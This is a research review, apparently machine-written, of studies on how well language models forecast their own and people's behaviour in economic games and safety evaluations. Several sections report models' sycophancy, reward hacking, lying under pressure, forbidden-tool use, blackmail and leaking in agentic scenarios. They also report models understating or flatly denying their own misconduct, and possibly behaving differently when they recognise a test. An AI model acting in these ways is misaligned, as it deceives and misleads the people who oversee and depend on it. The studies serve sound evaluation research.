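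Other games show the same contrast. In the prisoner's dilemma, Xie et al. (2024) found that four of five chatbots cooperated in 94 to 100 percent of runs, compared with about 45 percent of people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) had openly available models play with one fixed partner or changing partners. In both cases, Qwen cooperated in every round, and Falcon and Gemma in nearly every round. Phi and Llama varied more and sometimes approached the human rate. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such comparisons, lists a simulated market in which models also varied less than people.

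A model will therefore often make smaller errors about itself than about people, even if it knows nothing particular about itself.

### A score that allows for difficulty

Averaging over many people cancels the differences between individuals, but the averages still differ between experiments. In the 93 standard dictator games that the *Assessing* study lists, the average gift ranged from 12 to 60 percent. A fair comparison of models' forecasts of themselves and of people has to account for how much the results being forecast vary.

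One way is to compare the forecast with the best constant guess, meaning the single number that would have had the smallest error if a forecaster had given it for every game. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (mean absolute error of the forecast) / (mean absolute error of the best constant guess)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as good as the constant scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table shows two invented cases. In each game, a model gives away a percentage of the money and forecasts both that percentage and the average percentage that people give.

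| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Error of forecast | Error of best constant | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 46 | 46 | 54 | 54 | | | |
| Self-forecast | 51 | 51 | 49 | 49 | 5 | 4 | −0.25 |
| People's average gift | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | | | |
| Human forecast | 22 | 22 | 62 | 62 | 12 | 20 | 0.40 |

The forecast of people is better than the self-forecast, even though its error is larger. The self-forecast misses by 5 points, but a constant guess of 50 would have missed by 4, so its skill is 1 − 5/4 = −0.25. It also ranks the games in the wrong order. The forecast of people misses by 12 points, and a constant guess of 30 would have missed by 20, so its skill is 1 − 12/20 = 0.40. It overestimates giving in every game, but it correctly predicts that people give 40 points more in the last two games.

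A forecaster can score below zero and still be more useful than no forecast, because nobody knows the best constant until the results are in. Like a correlation, the score is undefined for a model that gives half in every game, because the best constant then has no error. A high score is also easy to get when the games differ in ways that anyone would expect to matter, such as whether the player can take money as well as give it.

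### How far GPT-4 overestimated human giving

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, collected the instructions of 106 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries and the participants' choices. They asked four chatbots to forecast the results. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, unlike Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, identified the three main groups of people: those who keep everything, those who split evenly and those who give everything away. But both GPT models underestimated how many people are selfish and overestimated how many are altruistic. GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024, so neither represents current models.

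The *Assessing* study is an earlier version of this work, with 108 instructions. The researchers gave GPT-4 each experiment's instructions in a new chat and asked it to imagine 1,000 people living in the experiment's country and estimate how many would make each choice. Across the 94 standard dictator games, people gave 30.6 percent on average, while GPT-4 forecast 42.4 percent. Its forecast was too high in 74 of the 94 games.

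| Share of people who gave | Actual (%) | GPT-4's forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7 | 22.3 |
| Half | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| Everything | 8.5 | 21.6 |

The forecast for even splits is probably a little too low because of how the researchers processed the answers. When GPT-4 gave a range, such as 5 to 9 euros out of 16, the researchers spread the people in that range evenly across it, which flattens any peak at half.

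People often use their own choices to forecast what others will do, as Molnar and Heintz found, but this doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's optimism well. If GPT-4 tends to split the money evenly, as GPT-4o does, and based its forecasts on its own choices, it should have forecast too many even splits. Instead it forecast too many people giving everything. Capraro and colleagues suggested in the earlier version that training a chatbot to give acceptable answers may have made it too positive about human altruism, but they could not test this.

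The list of 93 standard games is enough to calculate a skill score. GPT-4's forecasts missed the actual averages by 15.1 points on average, while the best constant guess, 30.7 percent, would have missed by 6.8 points, so GPT-4's skill was about −1.2. The best constant is known only in hindsight, but guessing 28.3 percent every time, the average in Engel's 2011 meta-study, would have missed by only 7.1 points. GPT-4's forecasts had almost no correlation with the actual averages (−0.03), so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would not have produced a positive score.

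Much of the error comes from one paper, which contributed 16 of the 93 games. Most of these 16 differ only in how they express a social norm. GPT-4 forecast that people would give 80 percent in the version with the word "approved", but they gave 23 percent. Without the 16 games, the average error falls to about 12 points and the skill score rises to about −0.7. GPT-4 seems to have expected an appeal to social norms to change behavior far more than it did.

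The list may also contain random error, since GPT-4 apparently answered most questions only once. In the researchers' printed example, its reply works out to an average gift of 37.5 percent, but the list gives 43.2 percent for the same experiment. Either the figures come from different runs or one is a mistake. Averaging several answers to each question might have reduced the 15-point error, but not the 12-point bias.

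GPT-4 did better at predicting how a change in the game would affect behavior. In eight of the experiments, the player could also take money from the other person. GPT-4 correctly forecast that fewer people would give and fewer would split the money evenly. But it greatly overestimated the amounts, forecasting that people would give 17.6 percent on average when they took 16.7 percent.

In six others, the player could transfer either everything or nothing, and only the verb differed. With "boost", 5 percent of people chose the altruistic option, and with "steal", 29.5 percent did. GPT-4 forecast 37 and 55 percent. Its forecasts for the six verbs were about 25 percentage points too high on average, so their skill score was about −3.4, even though their correlation with the actual rates was 0.91. Most of that correlation comes from "steal", the one verb whose effect GPT-4 clearly predicted.

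### Newer models believe too many promises

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the dictator-game forecasts with current models. Two more recent studies used other games.

In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used records of 42 students at a Chinese university who played a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. Each student played six rounds with each of five GPT-4o agents that had different personalities, and could talk with the agent before every decision. Eight openly available models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then estimated the probability that the student would cooperate in a given round.

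On average, these forecasts neither overestimated nor underestimated how often students cooperated. When the models saw only the earlier decisions, a randomly chosen round of cooperation had an 80 percent chance of receiving a higher forecast than a randomly chosen round of betrayal. This task was easier than GPT-4's, because a student's earlier decisions help a lot in predicting the next one.

When the models also read the conversation, they trusted students' announcements too much. Students sometimes announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, usually to cooperate. The models put the probability of that choice at 13 percent before reading the announcement and 69 percent afterwards, but students followed through on 40 percent of these announcements. Reading the conversation raised the models' accuracy from 76 to 95 percent in rounds where students did what they had said, and lowered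 it from 65 to 17 percent in rounds where they did not. Over all rounds with an announcement, accuracy hardly changed, from 73 to 74 percent. Those figures imply that students kept about 73 percent of all their announcements, so a forecaster who believed every one would have been right about as often as the models were.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also describe a study in which Gonzalez-Fernandez et al. had GPT-5 forecast people's choices in three games from what the players said beforehand. GPT-5 was more accurate on average than human forecasters, but much less accurate at forecasting betrayal than cooperation.

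So newer models can accurately predict how often people cooperate and still be too trusting when predicting who will. Neither result shows whether they still overestimate how much people give to strangers when nobody has promised anything.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

In the studies above, models forecast only people. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also asked models about themselves. They used the whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone who witnesses a crime has to decide whether to report it, even if the criminal is a friend or relative.

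Each prompt described a fraud, a burglary or an assault at one of four levels of seriousness. The assaults, for example, ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones. The criminal was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member of the witness. The prompt ended with one of three questions:

- "Is it right to report it in that situation?"
- "Do people report it in that situation?"
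- "Do you report it in that situation?"

Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. With variations in the wording, there were 432 prompts per question. The six models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.1.

On average, the models answered that reporting was right more than 90 percent of the time and that they would report more than 90 percent of the time. They answered that people report only about half the time. Their answers about people depended strongly on the witness's relationship to the criminal and the seriousness of the crime, while their answers about themselves changed much less. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting was right, citing property rights and justice, but that people don't report, citing loyalty.

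Kim and colleagues interpret this as models choosing by moral rules rather than by what they know about people, but the prompt's wording allows a simpler explanation. The prompt describes "someone" who witnesses a crime by "their parent" or "their close friend", and this is followed by the question "Do you report it". The criminal is the witness's parent or friend, not the model's. A reader who took the question literally would have no personal loyalty to weigh and might reasonably report everyone.

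*Mind the Gap*, an abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the study, offers the related explanation that models form no real bonds with anyone. If so, a model that expects to report a friend as readily as a stranger may be forecasting its own behavior correctly.

The study can't settle whether models forecast themselves better than they forecast people, because the researchers never gave a model the chance to report anybody. "Do you report it" is a hypothetical question, so a model's answer is closer to a self-forecast than to a choice. The forecast is also coarse, because the model can answer only yes or no.

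The researchers also didn't collect data on what people do. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, but they judged whether each case *should* be reported, so their answers can't show whether the models predicted people's behavior correctly. The paper gives the average difference between the models and the annotators as 22.7 points in one place and 25.4 in another. It also says in one place that each prompt ran three times and in another that it ran once. DeepSeek V3.1 gave usable answers to only 82 percent of the questions about itself, compared with over 99 percent of the other questions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

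Models don't always forecast more reporting for "you" than for "people." In an extra test with four versions of OLMo, an openly available model, three forecast that they would report more often than people would, by 21 to 48 percentage points. The fourth forecast that people would report 75 percent of the time and that it would do so only 60 percent of the time.

### How this compares with people

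The table compares Epley and Dunning's donation experiment with the closest measurements on models, in percentage points.

| Difference | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of others minus what others did | +5 (donations) | +12 (GPT-4, dictator games) |
| Forecast of self minus own conduct | +18 (donations) | Not measured |
| Forecast of self minus forecast of others | +13 (donations) | About +40 (six models, reporting a crime) |

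The two figures for models come from separate studies of different models and acts. One shows that GPT-4 overestimated how much people give, and the other that six models expected to report crimes more often than they thought people would. We can only infer that any one model makes both errors, or that either pattern extends to other games. The 12-point gap between models' altruism ratings and their choices suggests that models also overestimate their own altruism, but the ratings were not forecasts.

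The first and third rows together look like the human pattern, in which people think well of others and better of themselves. The students only imagined that they differed from others, but a model may really differ from people. GPT-4o gives half in a dictator game and people give about 31 percent, so GPT-4o is about 19 points more generous. If it forecast half for itself and, as GPT-4 did, about 42 percent for people, it would think it was only about 8 points more generous. It would be right about itself but would overestimate people's generosity, which is the opposite of the students' mistake.

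Models also seem to hold themselves and people to different standards when no forecast is involved. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models used base rates accurately in their own judgments but condemned a person who made the same judgments. The researchers had predicted that Claude would condemn the person more than GPT-4o, because Claude's developer trains it on an explicit set of values. They found Claude more rigid but no more consistent between itself and others. So a model's low opinion of what people do may be a poor guide to what it will do itself.

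### A test with all four measurements

To tell whether models forecast themselves better than they forecast people, researchers need a model's forecasts of its own choices and of people's choices, along with the actual choices of both, in the same games. No published study seems to have collected all of these data.

Most of what is needed to test this already exists. Capraro and colleagues have published the instructions and human results for over a hundred experiments. Einwiller and colleagues had models play dictator games using task descriptions from experiments on people. The remaining step is to give the same models the exact text of each experiment in separate conversations and ask for forecasts.

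The two forecasts should use matching questions. A model could estimate in how many of 100 runs it would give nothing, less than half, half, more than half or everything, and then how many of 100 people would do each. If one question asked about "you" and the other about "people in general", any difference might come from the wording, as it did for Critcher and Dunning's students.

The games also have to change the model's choices, and a short pilot would show which experiments do. Having the model advise another player would work for several models, but researchers would need new human data.

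The comparison is also difficult because a model may have read the published results of an experiment with people, but it can't have read the results of its own future runs. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have recited published results, because its forecasts were about 11 points too high even for experiments that were online before 2021, when its training data ended. Newer models may have read more of this literature, including the benchmark itself, so the comparison should include at least some new, unpublished human results.

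Finally, the comparison needs many independent experiments. Dropping a single paper changed GPT-4's skill score from −1.2 to −0.7, so a small difference between a model's score for itself and its score for people could depend entirely on which papers were included. Researchers can measure this uncertainty by recalculating both scores many times on random selections of papers. They should sample whole papers rather than individual experiments, because experiments from the same paper tend to share errors.

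## Does the forecast describe this model or AI assistants in general?

A model could forecast its own choices fairly well just by describing how chatbots usually behave, without any special knowledge of itself. To test for this, a researcher has to ask one model about itself and about AI assistants in general, then compare both answers with what that model does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar) does this with nine public tests of behavior. None is an economic game, but one, MASK, measures lying.

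### Nine tests and twelve entries

Blandfort and Pawar split each test into conditions and measured how often a model showed the behavior in each one. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is a school subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. The last column of the table gives the number of conditions used for the final results.

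| Test | What counts | One condition | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | A school subject | 23 |
| Capability | Answering an exam question correctly | A school subject | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer the model thinks is wrong because it earns more points | A school subject | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Approving loans, jobs or parole more or less often than for a 40-year-old white man | A type of decision and a group of applicants | 33 |
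| MASK | Asserting something the model doesn't believe, under pressure from the prompt | A topic and a style of pressure | 9 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool when a safe one would do | A task | 10 |
| Airline policy | Making a change that the airline forbids | A type of request | 7 |
| Airline hand-offs | Passing the customer to a human | A type of request | 7 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting a person die | A goal and a threat to it | 24 |

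The twelve entries cover nine models. Six are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano, with one entry each. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have two entries each, one with reasoning off and one with a low level of reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar held out some of the conditions as a test split. They chose their question wordings on the other conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the test split once. This kept them from picking whichever wording happened to work on the test data. Nine of their thirteen expectations held, one held in part and three failed.

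For each entry and test, the researchers calculated the correlation between forecast and measured rates across the conditions. Of the 108 pairings of twelve entries and nine tests, they dropped nine because the model never showed the behavior and six because the measured rates were too noisy, which left 93. Some of the correlations rest on only seven conditions, so the averages are much more reliable than any single correlation.

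### Asking about "you" and asking about AI agents

Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general". They asked for both kinds from a description alone and from the exact items, with up to 20 items per condition and a separate forecast for each item. In the tests with tools, the model saw only the start of a run, not the many steps that follow.

| Forecast | What it draws on | Average correlation with the model's conduct |
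|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | Description | 0.04 |
| Other models' self-forecasts, averaged | Description | 0.10 |
| Generic-AI forecast | Description | 0.16 |
| Self-forecast | Exact items | 0.24 |
| Generic-AI forecast | Exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' self-forecasts, averaged | Exact items | 0.35 |
| Cross-model baseline | Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

Given only a description, models could barely predict in which conditions they would misbehave more. Blandfort and Pawar also explained how they measured the behavior, without showing any items, and the forecasts got no better. Showing the exact items did help, probably because small details can control what a model does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After they renamed two of the code's parameters from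 "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A general description of the task would not mention those names.

Within the same pairings, forecasts were 0.03 worse on average when the question asked about "you" than when it asked about AI agents in general, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better. Any advantage from asking a model about itself is therefore very small.

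The figure of 0.35 for other models' forecasts needs more cautious interpretation. Those forecasts were about the other models, yet they predicted this model's behavior better than its own forecast did. Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their random errors, though, so this model's single forecast had a disadvantage. Comparing one model's answers with another's would be fairer.

### Whose conduct do the answers fit?

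Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's self-forecasts against the measured behavior of every model in the pool. If a model's forecasts draw on self-knowledge, they should match its own behavior better than any other model's.

With the exact items, the forecasts had an average correlation of 0.27 with the forecaster's own conduct and 0.25 with that of other models. (The first figure differs from 0.24, presumably because this analysis skips forecasts that were the same for every condition.) On the conditions used for tuning, the advantage for the forecaster's own conduct had been larger in PropensityBench and the capability test, and Blandfort and Pawar recorded that they expected this again in the frozen split. There the advantage was −0.11 in PropensityBench and 0.03 in the capability test, so this expectation failed, as did two others.

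A difference of 0.02 is very weak evidence of privileged access, because one model's answers predict a different model almost as well as they predict the model that gave them. Three follow-up experiments, all on the tuning conditions, gave the same result.

In one experiment, the six smaller models forecast how well every model in the group would do in each school subject, with the models identified by name. Models' forecasts about themselves had an average correlation of 0.16 with their actual results, compared with 0.15 for forecasts about others. All five of the other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's results better than Llama did.

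In another test, the models read a record of a model's measured rates in some conditions and forecast its rates in the rest. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's. The records were useful, but models had no advantage in reading their own.

The last experiment compared each model's forecast for itself with its forecast for AI assistants. If asking about "you" drew on self-knowledge, a model should forecast more misbehavior for itself than for AI assistants in the conditions where it misbehaves more than other models do. The correlation between the forecast difference and the actual difference was between −0.03 and 0.05 in all four versions of the questions.

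The question about AI assistants in general may also draw on self-knowledge, and some evidence suggests that it does. When models saw exam questions and forecast how a named rival would do, their forecasts matched their own results (0.28) better than the rival's (0.21). Models seem to partly work through a question as they read it, and that affects the forecast whoever it is about. But this would help a model forecast only the items in front of it, and it gave almost no advantage in the frozen split. Rewriting the questions so that "you" never appeared before the last sentence also made no difference. With the exact items, forecasts about "you" then scored 0.37 and those about AI assistants scored 0.38.

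### "You" lowers the forecast of harm

Across the six tests in which a high rate is harmful, asking about "you" instead of AI agents lowered the forecast by 15 percentage points, and by 9 with the exact items. The table shows the average error (forecast minus conduct, in percentage points) of forecasts made from a description. Some differences are off by a point because of rounding.

| Test | Self-forecast | Generic-AI forecast | Shift caused by "you" |
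|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Airline hand-offs | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| DiscrimEval | −2 | −5 | +3 |

Models forecast their own behavior more favorably than that of AI assistants in general, predicting less harm and more correct answers on exam questions. In DiscrimEval, where neither a higher nor a lower rate is flattering, asking about "you" hardly changed the forecast.

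Over all nine tests, the models' self-forecasts were 19 points too low and their forecasts for AI agents were 7 points too low. The students in Epley and Dunning's study were similarly somewhat too generous about their peers and much too generous about themselves. So part of the models' idealizing bias comes from the word "you", and part comes from an overly favorable view of AI assistants. In PropensityBench, that view accounts for nearly all of the error.

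Models' forecasts for themselves can be more flattering than their forecasts for AI agents in general and still be more accurate. In the reward-hacking test, models greatly overestimated how often AI agents would choose the wrong answer for points, but their forecasts for themselves were almost exactly right on average. Across all the tests, asking about AI agents in general removed much of the bias, but those forecasts missed by an average of 27 points, compared with 25 for the self-forecasts. Both did worse than the cross-model baseline, which missed by 18 points and had almost no bias.

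The size of the bias also depends on which pairings are included. Blandfort and Pawar's averages leave out the models that never misbehaved, for which a forecast of "never" would have been correct. Five of the twelve entries showed no misconduct in the agentic misalignment scenarios. If their forecasts were also zero, the average error over all twelve would be about 19 points instead of 33.

Models' forecasts for themselves and for a typical assistant differ in kind as well as in size. When asked "would you", a model often states a policy ("I would not") and forecasts exactly 0, whereas it estimates a frequency for a typical assistant. In an experiment with the six smaller models, 72 percent of their answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49 percent of their answers about a typical assistant.

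Critcher and Dunning found that people judge an individual more kindly than a population, which may explain why models give lower forecasts for "you" than for "AI agents in general". Blandfort and Pawar tested a version of this explanation by asking about a single "typical capable AI assistant" in 100 situations, and the answers were still lower for "you". But a typical assistant is not a specific model. When the six smaller models forecast how often a named model would use the forbidden tools in PropensityBench, they flatly denied that it would for every model named, including competitors' models. They may therefore make this denial about any identifiable model, not just themselves.

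*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. When researchers told models that they were a different model, the models' preferences followed the assigned identity rather than their true one. If models flatter whichever model they are told they are, that would explain how the word "you" can lower a forecast without making it more specific to the model.

Models might also be able to forecast their own behavior but deny it when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that lets people report sensitive behavior without admitting to it outright. The model sees a list of behaviors and reports only how many of them it would do. The forecast is the difference between its counts with and without the sensitive behavior on the list. These forecasts had zero correlation with conduct. Asking in slang and adding a reassurance that models do this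 all the time usefully reduced denial only in Llama 4 Maverick. More explicit wording made matters worse. When the question explained that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast dropped from 75 percent to 0.

### Lying under pressure

MASK comes closest to a game of honesty. The researchers first ask a model neutrally whether a statement is true, then use a system prompt to push it to claim the opposite. They count a lie when the model contradicts its first answer. The models forecast how often they would lie for each combination of topic and style of pressure.

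The table gives rank correlations, which compare only the order of the conditions, because Blandfort and Pawar report them for every kind of forecast. The ordinary correlations for the self-forecast are similar, at 0.08 from a description and 0.20 from the exact items. The baseline's ordinary correlation is 0.73.

| Forecast | Draws on | Rank correlation | Forecast minus actual lying (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
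| Self-forecast | Description | 0.11 | −34 |
| Generic-AI forecast | Description | 0.32 | −19 |
| Other models' self-forecasts, averaged | Description | 0.47 | |
| Self-forecast | Exact items | 0.22 | +15 |
| Generic-AI forecast | Exact items | 0.37 | +28 |
| Other models' self-forecasts, averaged | Exact items | 0.28 | |
| Cross-model baseline | Other models' measured lying | 0.64 | |

With only nine conditions, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in this column mean little, but the baseline's lead is large enough to take seriously. How often other models lie under a given kind of pressure predicts how often this one will much better than its own forecast does, which is barely informative. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, also did far better than the self-forecasts once it had seen some of a model's measured lying rates. Its forecasts for the remaining conditions had a correlation of 0.68 with the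 model's behavior.

When models forecast their lying from a description of the test, they underestimated it by 34 points. When they read the actual prompts, they overestimated it by 15 points, which happened in no other harmful test, so we can't assume that models always underestimate their own lying. Perhaps a prompt that openly demands a lie looks harder to resist than it is. Asking about "you" still produced a more flattering forecast, as the models expected 13 points more lying from AI agents than from themselves.

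Models ranked the conditions better when they didn't have to give a number. When they were asked which of two sets of prompts would make them lie more often, their choices had a correlation of 0.47 with their behavior, compared with 0.20 for their numerical forecasts from the same items.

### Larger models and more reasoning

More capable models were not clearly better at forecasting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier and smaller models on only four tests (sycophancy, capability, reward hacking and DiscrimEval), because some frontier models behaved almost identically in every condition of the tests with tools. When forecasting from a description, the frontier models were better than the smaller ones by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. With the exact items, the frontier models averaged 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32.

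That interval does not rule out a real improvement. A gain of 0.17 would be modest, but several times the overall correlation of 0.04. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to claim that any gain was below 0.05, but withdrew the claim because the interval was too wide. Across the twelve entries, models that scored higher on exam questions also tended to forecast their own choices better (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

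When the models saw the exact items, reasoning improved GPT-5.5's forecasts of its own choices by 0.06 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 0.19. It improved their forecasts about AI agents in general more, by 0.26 and 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts of both kinds hardly changed. Thinking longer seems to help a model work out how an assistant would respond to a prompt, but not what is distinctive about itself.

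The frontier models are also hard to test because some of them rarely misbehave. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the ten PropensityBench conditions, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 did anything harmful in the agentic misalignment scenarios, in 20 runs per condition. These results contain no differences in behavior for a forecast to predict. The models may be safer, or they may recognize a well-known public test and behave accordingly, and the study can't determine which. If they recognize the tests, they could behave differently elsewhere from what was measured or forecast.

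*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) independently tests whether larger models predict their own behavior better, using 18 models and questions about math, code, safety and fairness. In one task, a model predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer. Each model's score is how much it beats a rule that always gives the most common outcome, and several smaller or mid-sized models beat this rule by more than stronger frontier models did. In one example, a misleading sentence in a simple math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, though both had predicted no change.

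Another example from the paper shows how a generic forecast goes wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92 percent chance that it would use Python's built-in max() function to solve a small coding problem, because "max() is the idiomatic and most common choice". It used the function in one of five attempts. The forecast may well have been right about what programmers do.

### How much is there to know about one model?

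A self-forecast can show self-knowledge only where a model behaves differently from other models. For each test, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of behavior specific to one model, which limits how much self-knowledge a forecast could show.

The share is highest for the airline's policy. It is 76 percent for DiscrimEval, 69 percent for the airline hand-offs and 62 percent for PropensityBench. For reward hacking, the baseline's correlation of 0.89 limits the share to at most 21 percent (1 − 0.89²), even with perfectly measured rates. By the same calculation, it is at most 31 percent for exam results and 47 percent for MASK. All these figures would probably be lower if the pool included more models from the same companies.

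Reward hacking is therefore a poor test of self-knowledge, because even a model that knew everything distinctive about itself might add little to what other models' conduct predicts. The airline's policy should be a good test, but there the self-forecasts correlated at only 0.11 with the exact items. That could reflect a lack of self-knowledge, but forecasting a long conversation from its opening is also hard, and the result comes from only seven conditions.

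The best evidence that the forecasts capture something specific to the model comes from the DiscrimEval and sycophancy tests. In both, self-forecasts made from the exact items added some accuracy after controlling for the cross-model baseline (partial correlations of 0.15 and 0.21, respectively). Blandfort and Pawar had expected the DiscrimEval result but not the sycophancy one. Across all the tests, the added contribution was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. This contribution is real but small, and it may come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

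### Giving, trust and honesty in games

If self-forecasts in games work the same way, models will mostly describe a typical assistant, which splits the money evenly in a dictator game. If each of the ten models that Cook and colleagues tested had forecast giving half when addressed as the player, four would have been right to within about 4 points. But the average gift was 33.5 percent, so the forecasts would have been 16.5 points too generous on average, and 50 points too generous for Gemma 3. An idealizing bias of that size could appear without any self-flattery, because several models don't behave like the fair-minded assistant they would be describing.

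Asking about "you" might raise the forecast further, since giving reflects well on the giver. The only direct evidence on behavior that reflects well on the model comes from the exam test, where asking about "you" raised the forecast by 7 points when it was based on a description and by 2 when it was based on the exact items. This is only weak evidence that the same would happen in a dictator game, because answering correctly is different from being generous. The models Andric tested rated themselves as more altruistic than their choices were, but they did not rate AI assistants in general for comparison.

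Money games may reveal self-knowledge better than some of the nine tests, because models make such different choices in them. For the ten models that played the dictator game, predicting each model's gift from the average of the other nine would be off by about 15 points, only slightly better than always guessing half. A model that could predict how its own gift would differ from an even split would easily beat both methods.

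In trust games, a generic forecast can be even further off. Affonso's trust index ran from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, so if both models gave the same forecast, it would be wrong by at least 0.31 for one of them. Smaller differences can also be stable. Ou and colleagues found that Claude consistently sent 8 to 12 percent more than ChatGPT-4 and Bard in a single round. More recently, Za, Panos and Čuhel analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* and also found substantial differences between them.

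Za and colleagues found that models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when both were equally likely to make the same choice as the model. Cooperation depended on the expected match. This fits the forecasting results, in which naming the model itself did not make forecasts more accurate.

For honesty games, MASK suggests that other models' measured lying would predict a model's lying better than its own forecast would. A die-roll game could give a different result because it only offers a reward for lying, whereas MASK openly tells the model to deceive. Models may differ more when they decide for themselves whether to lie.

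A baseline from other models works only if the researchers measured those models on the same prompts. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) rewrote seven economic tasks, including the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, in many ways that left the payoffs unchanged. They used some versions to fit a simple rule that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then applied the rule to another version. It often predicted worse than a rule fitted directly to the new version. Step-by-step reasoning improved the match on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did better than the others.

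The models tested were mostly small and are now old, but the result also limits what a forecast can tell us. If a model gives a different amount when the player is called "Employee 47" instead of "Player A", then its forecast "I would give half" applies at best to one wording. A forecast about AI assistants in general has the same weakness, and so does a measurement of other models taken from a differently worded game.

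## Can introspection or training improve self-forecasts?

Blandfort and Pawar found that models forecast themselves no better than they forecast AI assistants in general. One reason may be that ordinary training never rewards a model for knowing its own habits. Several groups have tried to teach models their own habits by training them on their own answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported the first prominent success and introduced the claim that models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

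### Training a model on its own answers

Binder and colleagues had models predict a single property of an answer, because a model asked to predict the whole answer could just answer the prompt. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its response would be "u". Models also predicted whether they would produce an even number, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, which was the closest the study came to an economic game. The models had to forecast without reasoning first, and the researchers collected the actual answers in separate conversations at temperature 0.

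Before training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, continuing their training on new examples that each paired a question about the model's own answer with the correct reply. After 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of tasks it had not trained on rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

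GPT-4o might have learned from the examples what it tends to say, as any outside observer could. To check this, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about GPT-4o. The table shows how often each model's forecasts were right.

| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

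GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

The researchers also tested forecasts of rates. They drew 20 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and compared each answer's frequency with the probability the model had forecast. Training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, had an error of 21.3. Llama had seen only its most common answers in training, not how often it gave them. But these figures come from one task, predicting the second character of the next animal in a list, and Llama's gains were smaller on other properties.

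Binder and colleagues also changed a trained model's behavior to see whether its forecasts would follow. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples describing its new behavior. On prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent, so it was not just repeating memorized facts about its earlier self.

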